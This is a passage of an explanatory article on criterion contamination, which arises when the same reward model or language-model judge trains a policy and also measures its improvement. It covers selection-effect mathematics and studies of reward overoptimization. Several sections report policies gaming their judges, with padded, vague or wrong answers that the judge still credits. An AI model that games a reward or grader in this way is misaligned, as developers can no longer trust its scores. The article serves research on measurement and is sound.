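# Criterion contamination when reward models double as evaluation metrics

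## What is criterion contamination, and when does a reward model cause it?

Criterion contamination is a term from personnel psychology for when an outcome measure picks up something besides the quality it should measure. In machine learning, the same fault can arise when developers use one reward model, a program that scores outputs, both to improve a language model and to report how much it improved. If the language model has adapted to the reward model's mistakes, part of the reported gain comes from those mistakes rather than from better outputs.

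Suppose a team is building a model that answers questions about household finance. Experts cost too much to grade hundreds of thousands of answers, so the team has a second, larger language model grade them from 1 to 10 and trains the first model to earn high grades. On new questions, the grader's average grade rises from 6.1 to 7.9, and the team reports a gain of 1.8 points. But the grader also favors long, confident-sounding answers, and training has made the answers longer and more confident as well as, perhaps, more useful. The team cannot tell from the grades alone whether greater usefulness accounts for 1.5 points of the gain or 0.3.

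The numbers are invented, but researchers have documented both biases. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a position paper and survey, lists them among the known faults of automated scorers, along with a focus on style over content and verdicts that depend on the order of the two answers.

### How a score steers a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. The policy writes an answer, a scorer rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. This loop runs many thousands of times. In the best-known arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a model that predicts their choices, and that model supplies the ratings. In the broad sense, a *reward model* is any scorer whose judgments steer the policy. That includes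 a *judge*, a language model that scores or compares outputs for training or evaluation.

Many judges work from a *rubric*, a weighted list of requirements. For the finance model, one item might require the answer to mention fees and another to ask about existing debts. The judge checks each item, and the weighted sum is the score. Gehrmann notes that Google's developers describe rubric-based scoring as an important part of Gemini 2.5's later training.

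A scorer can also influence outputs without any training. In *best-of-n selection*, the policy writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. That answer may have scored highest because it was right or because it was long. Developers filter training examples in much the same way. Whatever the method, the score it increases is the *optimized signal*. The *evaluation instrument* is the whole procedure behind the reported result: the scorer, its prompts, the rubric and the rule for combining scores. The finance team used its optimized signal as its evaluation instrument.

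### The supervisor who saw the test score

Psychologists who design hiring tests have to show that people who do well on the test go on to do well in the job. They call their measure of job performance the *criterion*. Outside the military, it is usually a supervisor's rating. According to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991), this is because ratings are easy to get and cost little, and clients find it plausible that supervisors can judge the people they are responsible for. Developers could give much the same reasons for using a language model as a judge.

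The standard example of contamination appears in *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). A supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test, then rates the employee's decision making. Knowing the score may shape the rating as much as the employee's ability does, or more. A researcher who then correlates test scores with ratings will find that the test predicts performance, partly because the scores influenced the ratings.

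Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but gave little thought to building the criteria used to validate them. They sorted the possible faults in a criterion into four kinds. The definitions below follow SIOP's adaptation, and the examples apply them to the finance judge.

| Bias | Definition | Example in a judge's score |
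|---|---|---|
| Criterion deficiency | The criterion omits relevant elements | The rubric has no item for correct arithmetic |
| Criterion contamination | The criterion includes extraneous elements | Of two equally good answers, the longer one scores higher |
| Scale-unit bias | The units of the scale are unequal | Moving from 6 to 7 takes much less improvement than moving from 8 to 9 |
| Criterion distortion | The elements carry the wrong weights | Friendly tone counts for as much as accuracy |

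Defining deficiency and contamination requires first saying what the measure is for. In evaluating a model, this is the *target quality*, meaning what the evaluation should measure, as distinct from any score for it. Personnel psychology has a similar idea in Robert Thorndike's "ultimate criterion" of 1949, the complete final goal of a selection or training programme. Every practical measure only approximates that goal.

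Criterion deficiency is the part of the target quality that the measure leaves out. The most harmful historical example may be the selection of American air crews in the Second World War. The Army Air Force checked its pilot tests against completion of advanced training, which they predicted very well. When the Army sent 1,311 men into pilot training with no aptitude requirement, everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, against 23.9 percent of those in the highest. To measure success in combat, Captain John Jenkins and his Navy colleagues asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name men they would gladly fly with in combat and men they would not. None of the tests built to predict training success strongly predicted the combat measures, and the Army's own combat studies found the same. Nominations by comrades are an imperfect criterion too, so the result does not prove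 that the tests were useless in combat, but it does mean that years of good validation figures had given no information about whether they were useful there.

Criterion contamination is variation in a measure that comes from something other than the target quality. *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures*, a chapter of a 1991 National Research Council study, gives the example of grades in a military training course, which come largely from written tests. The grades may be contaminated by verbal ability, which matters more in the classroom than on the job. They may also be deficient if they leave out the handling of equipment. Supervisors' ratings have other contaminants. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, found that the ratings were very strongly associated with how much supervisors liked their subordinates,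 independent of the employees' ability.

Textbooks disagree slightly on what counts as criterion contamination. Brown, in *Evaluating Criterion*, includes random measurement error as well as systematic bias. Systematic bias matters far more for a reported gain. Random error that changes each time a judge runs will mostly average out over a few thousand freshly scored answers, but a judge that favors longer answers will favor them on every run.

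### Where the analogy holds

Not every contaminant does the same damage. According to the National Research Council, which cites Brogden and Taylor on the point, contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor correlates with the predictor, meaning the test under study. A little algebra shows why. Write the supervisor's rating as R = Q + E, where Q is true performance and E is everything else that moves the rating. For a test T, the covariance splits in the same way:

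Cov(T, R) = Cov(T, Q) + Cov(T, E)

The last term has nothing to do with performance, yet it raises the test's correlation with the rating. Suppose a test truly correlates 0.30 with performance, with both on a standard scale. If seeing the score leads the supervisor to add 0.3 to the rating for each standard deviation on the test, the observed correlation is 0.53. If the supervisor instead adds 0.3 for each standard deviation in the employee's looks, and looks are unrelated to the test and to performance, the observed correlation falls slightly, to 0.29. Both ratings are contaminated, but only the first makes the test look better than it is.

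A training gain splits the same way. Let S be the evaluation score of an output, Q its target quality on the same scale, and E the scorer's error, so that S = Q + E. Averaged over many outputs, before and after training, the change in score is

ΔS = ΔQ + ΔE

The term ΔE is the *inflation*, the part of the measured gain that doesn't reflect a gain in target quality. If a judge scores every answer one point too high both before and after training, the error cancels in the subtraction and there is no inflation. But a judge with a much smaller average error can inflate a gain badly if training moves the policy toward outputs that the judge overrates. A scorer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the risk of inflation. As with the hiring test, the risk depends on whether the error is related to the thing under study.

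The finance team knows only ΔS, so it cannot solve the equation for the two unknowns. To separate them, it needs an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same target quality that nobody has optimized for, such as grades from financial advisers who do not know which version of the model wrote each answer.

### Where it changes

In hiring, contamination distorts a correlation between two measurements of the same people, while in training it distorts the measured difference between two versions of a model. This distinction is mostly technical, and the two cases differ more importantly in how the error enters.

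The supervisor's error occurred because someone shared a test score that should have been confidential, and a researcher can prevent the problem by keeping the scores from the raters. Hiding which answers came from the trained model would do little to help the finance team. Its judge will still overrate those answers because the contamination is in their length and confident tone.

The error is systematic. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that scored well, and best-of-n selection keeps the output that scored highest. Neither procedure distinguishes points earned through quality from points earned through the scorer's error, so where the error is easier to exploit, optimization will tend to exploit it (the next section explains why the score then rises more than the quality). An early instance involved metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that a generated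 text shares with a human-written reference. Gehrmann recounts that when researchers began using these metrics as rewards, models learned to produce disfluent language that maximized the score. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Newer metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem significantly, but the learned scorers that followed have biases of their own.

Personnel psychology has a concept that is closer to this than the supervisor example. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, calls it "susceptibility to compromise," meaning how easily extended use damages a measure's original validity. Supervisors have little reason to distort ratings collected for research, but once the same ratings decide pay and promotion, supervisors and employees both have a stake in them and may start to game them. Gottfredson cites a 1983 finding by Bartlett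 that scores on the same performance measure, taken once for research and once for appraisal, are sometimes uncorrelated. A judge is less vulnerable than a supervisor in one respect, because its weights stay fixed while the policy trains against it. But the policy's answers shift toward those the judge scores too high, so checking the judge against human graders before training doesn't show how accurate it is on the answers the policy produces afterward.

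### Leaked questions are a different problem

Machine-learning researchers already use the word "contamination" for a different problem, benchmark data contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Writing new questions fixes that problem.

Using new test questions, as the finance team did, does not remove criterion contamination. During training, the policy learned a way of answering that the reward model overrates, and it will answer new questions the same way. Similarly, a student who has learned that an examiner gives marks for long introductions will score too well every year until the examiner changes, whereas a student who has only memorized last year's exam gains no advantage on this year's. (A later section discusses inflated test scores in schools.) A developer can therefore truthfully say that no test item appeared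 in the training data and still report an inflated gain. If test items have also leaked into the training data, replacing them fixes the leak but not the criterion contamination.

### Degrees of overlap

The finance team used a single judge for both jobs, but the scorer that shapes a policy and the scorer that evaluates it can be related in looser ways. What matters in each case is *shared error*: mistakes that two scorers make in the same direction on the same outputs. From closest to most distant, the main cases are these:

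1. Same scorer. One model with one prompt supplies both the optimized signal and the reported result, so every error that training rewarded counts again in the evaluation.
2. Same rubric, another scorer. A different model checks the same list of requirements. It may misread answers in different ways, but the rubric's omissions and bad weights carry over whole.
3. A scorer distilled from the other. Distillation trains a small, cheap model to reproduce a larger one's verdicts. A team might train against the small one and evaluate with the large one, and the copy will have taken on many of the original's errors along with its skill.
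4. Same model family. The two scorers are different sizes or generations from one developer, with much of their data and training method in common.
5. Similar training data. The scorers come from different developers but learned from much of the same text, or from the same collections of human preferences.

The cases are ordered roughly by how much the two scorers have in common, not by measured inflation, and neighbouring cases can switch order. For example, a distilled scorer with its own rubric may share more mistakes with its parent than an unrelated model using the parent's rubric does.

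Even the most distant case can involve substantial shared error. Gehrmann had several language models judge whether summaries of news articles were attributable to the source article, using 7,793 examples that people had already labelled. The models matched the human labels on roughly 70 to 74 percent of them. Two models from rival companies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, more than the 73 percent agreement reported among the human raters. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about 60 percent. To reach 89 percent, both must have disagreed with the human label on at least a fifth of the examples. Some of those labels were surely wrong, given how often the raters disagreed, so the true rate of joint mistakes is lower. Gehrmann concludes that the models rely on similar features. Nobody had trained a policy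 against either judge in this test, so it indicates how much shared error was available to exploit but doesn't estimate inflation.

Overlap can also develop gradually without anyone planning it. Researchers introduced the metric BLEURT in 2020 to evaluate generated text. It was included in a public comparison of translation metrics that same year, and in 2021 another group tried it as a reward model. Gehrmann describes this as a clear path from validated metric to reward. BLEURT is no longer an independent check on any system trained that way. Overlap can also arise less visibly, through training data. Developers commonly use metrics to generate the training data for reward models and, Gehrmann observes, pay little attention to which metrics those are. A team could then evaluate a system with a metric that had indirectly shaped its reward model, and have no record of the connection.

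### Two literatures that rarely meet

People who build reward models and people who build evaluation metrics both want a program that reads generated text and returns a score in line with expert human judgment. To see whether they read each other's work, Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, with about 10,000 citations per field per year, and sorted the cited works by keywords in their titles and abstracts, such as "metric", "reward" and "judge". Fewer than 10 percent of citations crossed from one field to another. Reward-model papers cited work on their own subject the most, in almost 40 percent of their citations, and drew mainly on machine-learning venues. For metrics papers the share was 15 to 20 percent, which Gehrmann attributes to the variety of that field, since a paper on metrics for summarization will also cite summarization research.

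Keyword matching is crude because a word like "policy" turns up in many papers unrelated to reward models, and the word "metric" may be missing from the abstract of a paper on an important metric. The sample of work on language-model judges was too small to support any conclusion. Still, the pattern was stable from year to year, and the venues of the cited papers also supported it.

The separation has practical drawbacks. One paper introducing a benchmark for reward models concluded that hard translation comparisons required more sophisticated mechanisms, but it tested no dedicated translation metrics. Gehrmann tested one, the three-year-old CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. It did clearly worse than GPT-4o on translations into English,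 so these results show only that a specialized metric can help in some cases.

The separation between the two fields probably also affects contamination, although the citation counts cannot establish this. A team that sees its reward model as a training tool and its metric as a measurement tool has little reason to ask whether the two make the same mistakes. Closer contact between the fields would encourage teams to ask, but it would also make it easier for one scorer to be used for both purposes. Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods and data standards but stay separate, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. On this view, developers should build reward models and metrics by the same best practices but not use one to replace the other.

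## Why does a score rise faster than quality when it is optimized?

Ordinary error in a reward model is enough to inflate a result, even if the error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. This is because selecting the outputs with the highest scores also tends to select outputs whose scores are too high. Best-of-n selection is the simplest example, since the policy never changes.

### Picking the best of n answers

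Suppose the policy writes n answers to a question. Each answer has a target quality Q, and the reward model gives it the reward

R = Q + a

where a is the reward model's fixed error on that answer, such as the household-finance judge's undeserved points for length.

Assume that Q and a are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Independence means that an answer's quality doesn't predict whether the reward model overrates it. It also means that the variances add, so var(R) = var(Q) + var(a). The standard deviation, sd(R), is the square root of that sum.

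The user receives the answer with the highest R. Let k be the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. k grows slowly with n, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For very large n it is close to √(2 log n), a standard result that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses in its proofs. The winning answer's reward is therefore k·sd(R) on average.

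Finding its quality takes one more step. Among all answers with the same reward r, some are good answers that the reward model scored fairly and some are worse answers that it overrated. When the variables are normal, the average quality of these answers is a straight-line function of r, with slope Cov(Q, R)/var(R). Because a is independent of Q, the covariance of Q with Q + a is just var(Q), and so

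average Q among answers with reward r = r · var(Q)/var(R)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. Best-of-n selection looks only at R, so the same line applies to the winner. Putting k·sd(R) in place of r gives three results:

gain in R = k·sd(R)

gain in Q = k·var(Q)/sd(R)

inflation = k·var(a)/sd(R)

Suppose the reward R is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with variance 1, and we select the highest-scoring of n = 100 samples. The standard deviation of R is 1.41, so selection raises the expected reward by 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. It raises expected quality by 2.51/1.41 = 1.77. The other half of the gain in reward comes from error, so a team that reported the reward would claim twice the improvement it had made.

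In this example, the policy wrote all 100 answers before the reward model scored any of them, no answer was dishonest, and no test question leaked. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders who estimate an item's value correctly on average still tend to overpay when they win, because the highest bid usually comes from someone who guessed too high.

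### How much of the gain is real

The real share of the improvement is the gain in Q divided by the gain in R, which equals var(Q)/var(R). This is also the squared correlation between reward and quality, because the correlation, Cov(Q, R)/(sd(Q)·sd(R)), simplifies to sd(Q)/sd(R).

Squaring makes respectable correlations look much worse. The table keeps n at 100 and measures everything in standard deviations of quality.

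| Correlation of reward with quality | Gain in reward | Gain in quality | Real share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.79 | 2.26 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 3.58 | 1.76 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 8.36 | 0.75 | 9% |

The worst reward model in the table shows the largest measured gain. Its errors spread the scores more widely, so the highest of 100 scores lies further from the average. This result assumes that the reward is on the same scale as quality, with error added. Pulling every score toward the average by the right amount would remove the inflation here, but choosing that amount requires knowing how large the errors are.

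The share of the gain in R that reflects real quality does not depend on n, the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the gain in R from 3.55 to 4.58 and the gain in Q from 1.77 to 2.29, so half of the measured gain is still inflation. In this model, harder optimization always improves quality, but by less than it raises the score.

The same arithmetic applies to training. Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives every output the same probability as the old one and grows as the two policies diverge. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed rewards, a policy at divergence K can raise its average reward by at most sd(R)·√(2K). Best-of-100 selection has a divergence of about 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The bound at that divergence is 2.69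 standard deviations, and best-of-100 reaches 2.51. As long as training favors outputs according to their reward alone, the real share of the gain is again the squared correlation.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions produce extreme values so rarely that a very high reward nearly always includes some real quality. Extreme values are more common in *heavy-tailed* distributions, where the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Financial returns are a well-known example.

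If a reward model's errors had heavy tails, hard selection would find mostly errors. Imagine that one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault that adds 100 points to its score. With ten candidates the fault hardly ever appears, and selection works as before. With 10,000 candidates there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them triggers it, and a faulty answer then wins however bad it is. (One fault of fixed size is not a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it does the same kind of damage.)

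*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this effect. It models optimization as keeping only the outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit. If the error in the reward is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining outputs falls back to the average for unselected outputs, even as the reward keeps rising. If the error instead has a thin enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the remaining outputs also rises without limit.

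Kwa and colleagues also show that a common safeguard can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward during training to keep the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable. With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no divergence by producing, on rare occasions, an output that the reward model hugely overrates. Training may not find such policies, though, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing.

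It is uncertain how often reward models have heavy-tailed error, but the available evidence is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on random strings of tokens and on text from a Llama chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked close to normal, and the one ambiguous case involved random strings that no sensible policy would produce. They then searched directly for strings with extreme rewards. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's usual reward, but the chat model was very unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it one percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from the chat model would exceed 13 nats. These tests measured rewards, not errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Heavy-tailed error remains a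 real possibility for future reward models, though these two showed little sign of it.

### When quality falls

When the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the real gain goes to zero but not below it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this kind of outcome the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, which can occur when the error depends on quality, optimizing the measure further does harm.

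Even thin-tailed error can stop progress when its size depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. On answers within one standard deviation of the average, its error has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But an answer with a reward of 10 is almost certainly a middling one with a large error, because an error of 9 is far more common than a quality of 10. However high the reward climbs, average quality levels off at one standard deviation above the average. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but the better middling answers need less error to reach a given reward, so they make up most of the answers with very high rewards. Quality stops rising either way.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign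 Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a worse case, in which the largest errors fall on the worst outputs and maximizing the measure drives quality to its minimum.

For language models, such dependence most likely arises because training leads to outputs unlike any that the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, so it learns to reward length. The policy then produces answers longer than any in those data, past the point where extra length helps, and the reward keeps rising. Training thus weakens the correlation between reward and quality, which might have been high at the start. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

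### The 2022 experiment

Researchers had often seen quality fall under heavy optimization before 2022, but tracing the decline took more human judgments than they could afford. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. In the notation above, the gold score stood in for Q and the proxy score was R.

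The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n selection: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. The α term grows linearly with d, as all gains do in the simple model, where they are proportional to √K. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and the proxy's mainly to the simple selection effect. The β term bends the curve downward, and they attribute most of it to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

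They found these formulas by trial, not from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. However, the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data for n up to 1,000, matched the results when they later ran n up to 60,000.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidates, a small proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 candidates, the proxy picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 candidates, it picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

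With larger reward models, the gold score could rise further before it began to fall, because β shrank steadily, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

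Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that distance is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n selection did for a similar gain.

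The experiment's gold model was itself a reward model, built on the same family of language models as the proxies, and any mistake it made counted as quality. Gao and colleagues say that their setting leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. Their curves show how far a policy can exploit differences between a proxy and the gold model. Differences between the gold model and human judgment would add further error.

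### What later work changed

The rise and fall also occurs without reward models of the 2022 kind. Direct alignment methods adjust a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, although it measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a rubric.

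Khalaf and colleagues list four ways quality can change as optimization increases: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and decline from the start. Not every inaccuracy in the score harms selection, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant offset, which cancels out of a measured gain, also leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged.

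Mathematics allows a test without a gold model, because a program can check the final answer. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) had 14 publicly available reward models each pick from as many as 1,024 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems. For each model, they compared the accuracy curve from selecting with the reward model to the curve from selecting with an answer key. Their "degree of overoptimization", γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the answer-key curve. A γ of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the answer key, and 1 means roughly that selecting with it gains nothing.

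With one of the two policies, γ ranged from 0.42 for the best reward model to 0.99 for the worst. When each reward model picked from 64 solutions, the best reached 56 percent accuracy and the worst 26 percent. γ measures lost gain, not inflation. In the simple normal model, γ equals one minus the correlation between reward and quality. That conversion is only a rough guide here because right-or-wrong answers are not normally distributed.

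Kim and colleagues also found that scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, predicted almost none of the variation in γ. A reward model passes an item by scoring a correct solution written by a person above an incorrect one from GPT-4. The model with the worst γ passed 95 percent of the time. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step, which made them much longer, that model's pass rate fell to 20 percent. It had apparently done well on the original test by scoring short solutions higher. Tests that compared several right and wrong solutions from many different language models tracked γ far better. But the test designs that tracked γ most closely were not the best at predicting results after reinforcement learning, and Kim and colleagues warn against making γ a target in its own right.

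Sometimes the score rises without any real gain in quality. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, with rewards from judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. In a typical case, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57 to 91 percent while true accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy improved by about five percentage points, so the problem for that policy was the judge's reward, not the training method. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even then. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before the policies were trained accepted fewer wrong answers afterward, and within a model family the larger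 judge was harder to fool. The result on judge size agrees with the 2022 finding on reward-model size, although Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Aouad and colleagues studied how much preference data the reward model needs. In their theory, the largest true gain that M comparisons can support at KL divergence K grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If the reward model was trained on too few comparisons, moving the policy further does not help. Collecting more comparisons also does not help while the policy stays close to where it began. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the attainable gain slowly. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 percent.

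They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, but log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They conclude that optimizing a reward is much like choosing among normal draws with noisy information, as in the simple model. Gold scores on the four prompts they examined were somewhat lopsided, so the slow growth does not seem to require an exactly normal distribution.

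Retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs is a natural response to the β term, since the reward model is then trained on the kind of outputs it has to score. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run of reinforcement learning into m rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β·d·log m to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same from round to round. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, later work found that repeated retraining slows the decline, with smaller benefits each time. In Gao and colleagues' calculation, retraining does not reduce the selection effect in the α term. A new reward model makes new errors, and choosing the outputs it scores highest favors the ones it overrates.

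## How much of the gain was real when researchers checked?

Checking a gain requires an audit measure, and good ones are expensive. The audit judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so it graded the policy only once every 20 training steps. The results of such checks have ranged from gains that held up in full to outputs worse than the policy produced before training.

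### One policy, two training judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the most detailed checks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions in one set of runs and 19,800 science questions in another. The reward was a judge's score using each question's own rubric. For each subject they trained the model twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

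Three leading models from rival companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the policies' answers as a panel that had no influence on training. Because the training judge and the panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics and arithmetic, any difference between their scores had to come from their verdicts on individual rubric items.

On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical items and 76 percent of science items. Most of its errors were cases where it wrongly gave credit, which happened on 10 percent of the medical items and 20 percent of the science items. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92 percent of items in both subjects and wrongly credited about 5 percent.

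### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues collected the policy's answers to 300 test questions per subject. At each of these checkpoints they looked only at newly credited items, which the training judge marked as met now but had not marked as met at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited items)

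Suppose the household-finance judge newly credits four items, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel models reject the item with weight 3, because the answer never asks about existing debts. Two of the three also reject the item with weight 2, but it doesn't count because the third accepts it. The exploitation rate is therefore 3/10, or 30 percent. The definition is cautious, since a majority vote would have given 50 percent.

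Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was for requirements that the whole panel judged unmet. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 percent and climbed by about 25 points.

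These percentages don't measure how much of the total gain was inflated. The exploitation rate leaves out items that the policy stops meeting, and it can count an item several times if the judge credits it on and off. It also rises when the policy runs out of real improvements, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before.

The panel's own scores are a more direct check. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's average reward rose from 0.246 before training to a peak of 0.379, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science it went from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. So the policy did get better at meeting the rubrics, but it had made most of that progress by step 150 in medicine and step 200 in science. The weak judge's score went on rising almost to the last checkpoint. (Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal computed from the policy's own probabilities, which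 a later section covers.)

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The weak-judge policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They say the policy lost 25 percent of its gain, but the scores in their table give about 20 percent. The strong-judge policy ended at 0.316, close to its peak. Training against the weak judge produced a real improvement, about 60 percent as large as the one from the strong judge. However, the grader for this test was GPT-4.1, from the same developer as both training judges, so shared error could have raised both results.

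The researchers also had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 cases in which the training judge wrongly gave credit, and sorted the explanations. In 36 percent, the item required several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for a point that the answer only implied or left without the required support. In the rest, it accepted something related to the requirement but not the same. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong judge, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more and more of the vague, nearly sufficient answers that both judges were already inclined to accept, rather than finding an exotic trick.

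*Rubric Dropout*, also from researchers at the data company Scale AI, describes a sharper decline. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check it on HealthBench-Hard. The training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while Claude's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to as much as 44.

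A constant gap between the two graders would not affect the measured gain, but the gap widened by 15 points, and if Claude's errors stayed the same throughout, that widening is inflation. On the final answers, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7 percent of the rubric items and Claude accepted 48.7 percent. Almost all of the disagreement was in one direction, with GPT-4o-mini accepting and Claude rejecting 41.5 percent of all items, and the reverse happening on 2.5 percent.

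In the same study's science run, Claude's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46. Late in the run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. These satisfied items about structure but contained little information.

### When the judge reads the rubric correctly

The panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, so its scores could not reveal flaws in the rubrics. To check for these, Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained base model, once with the rubric and once without it.

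With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions. Without it, they preferred the base model on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

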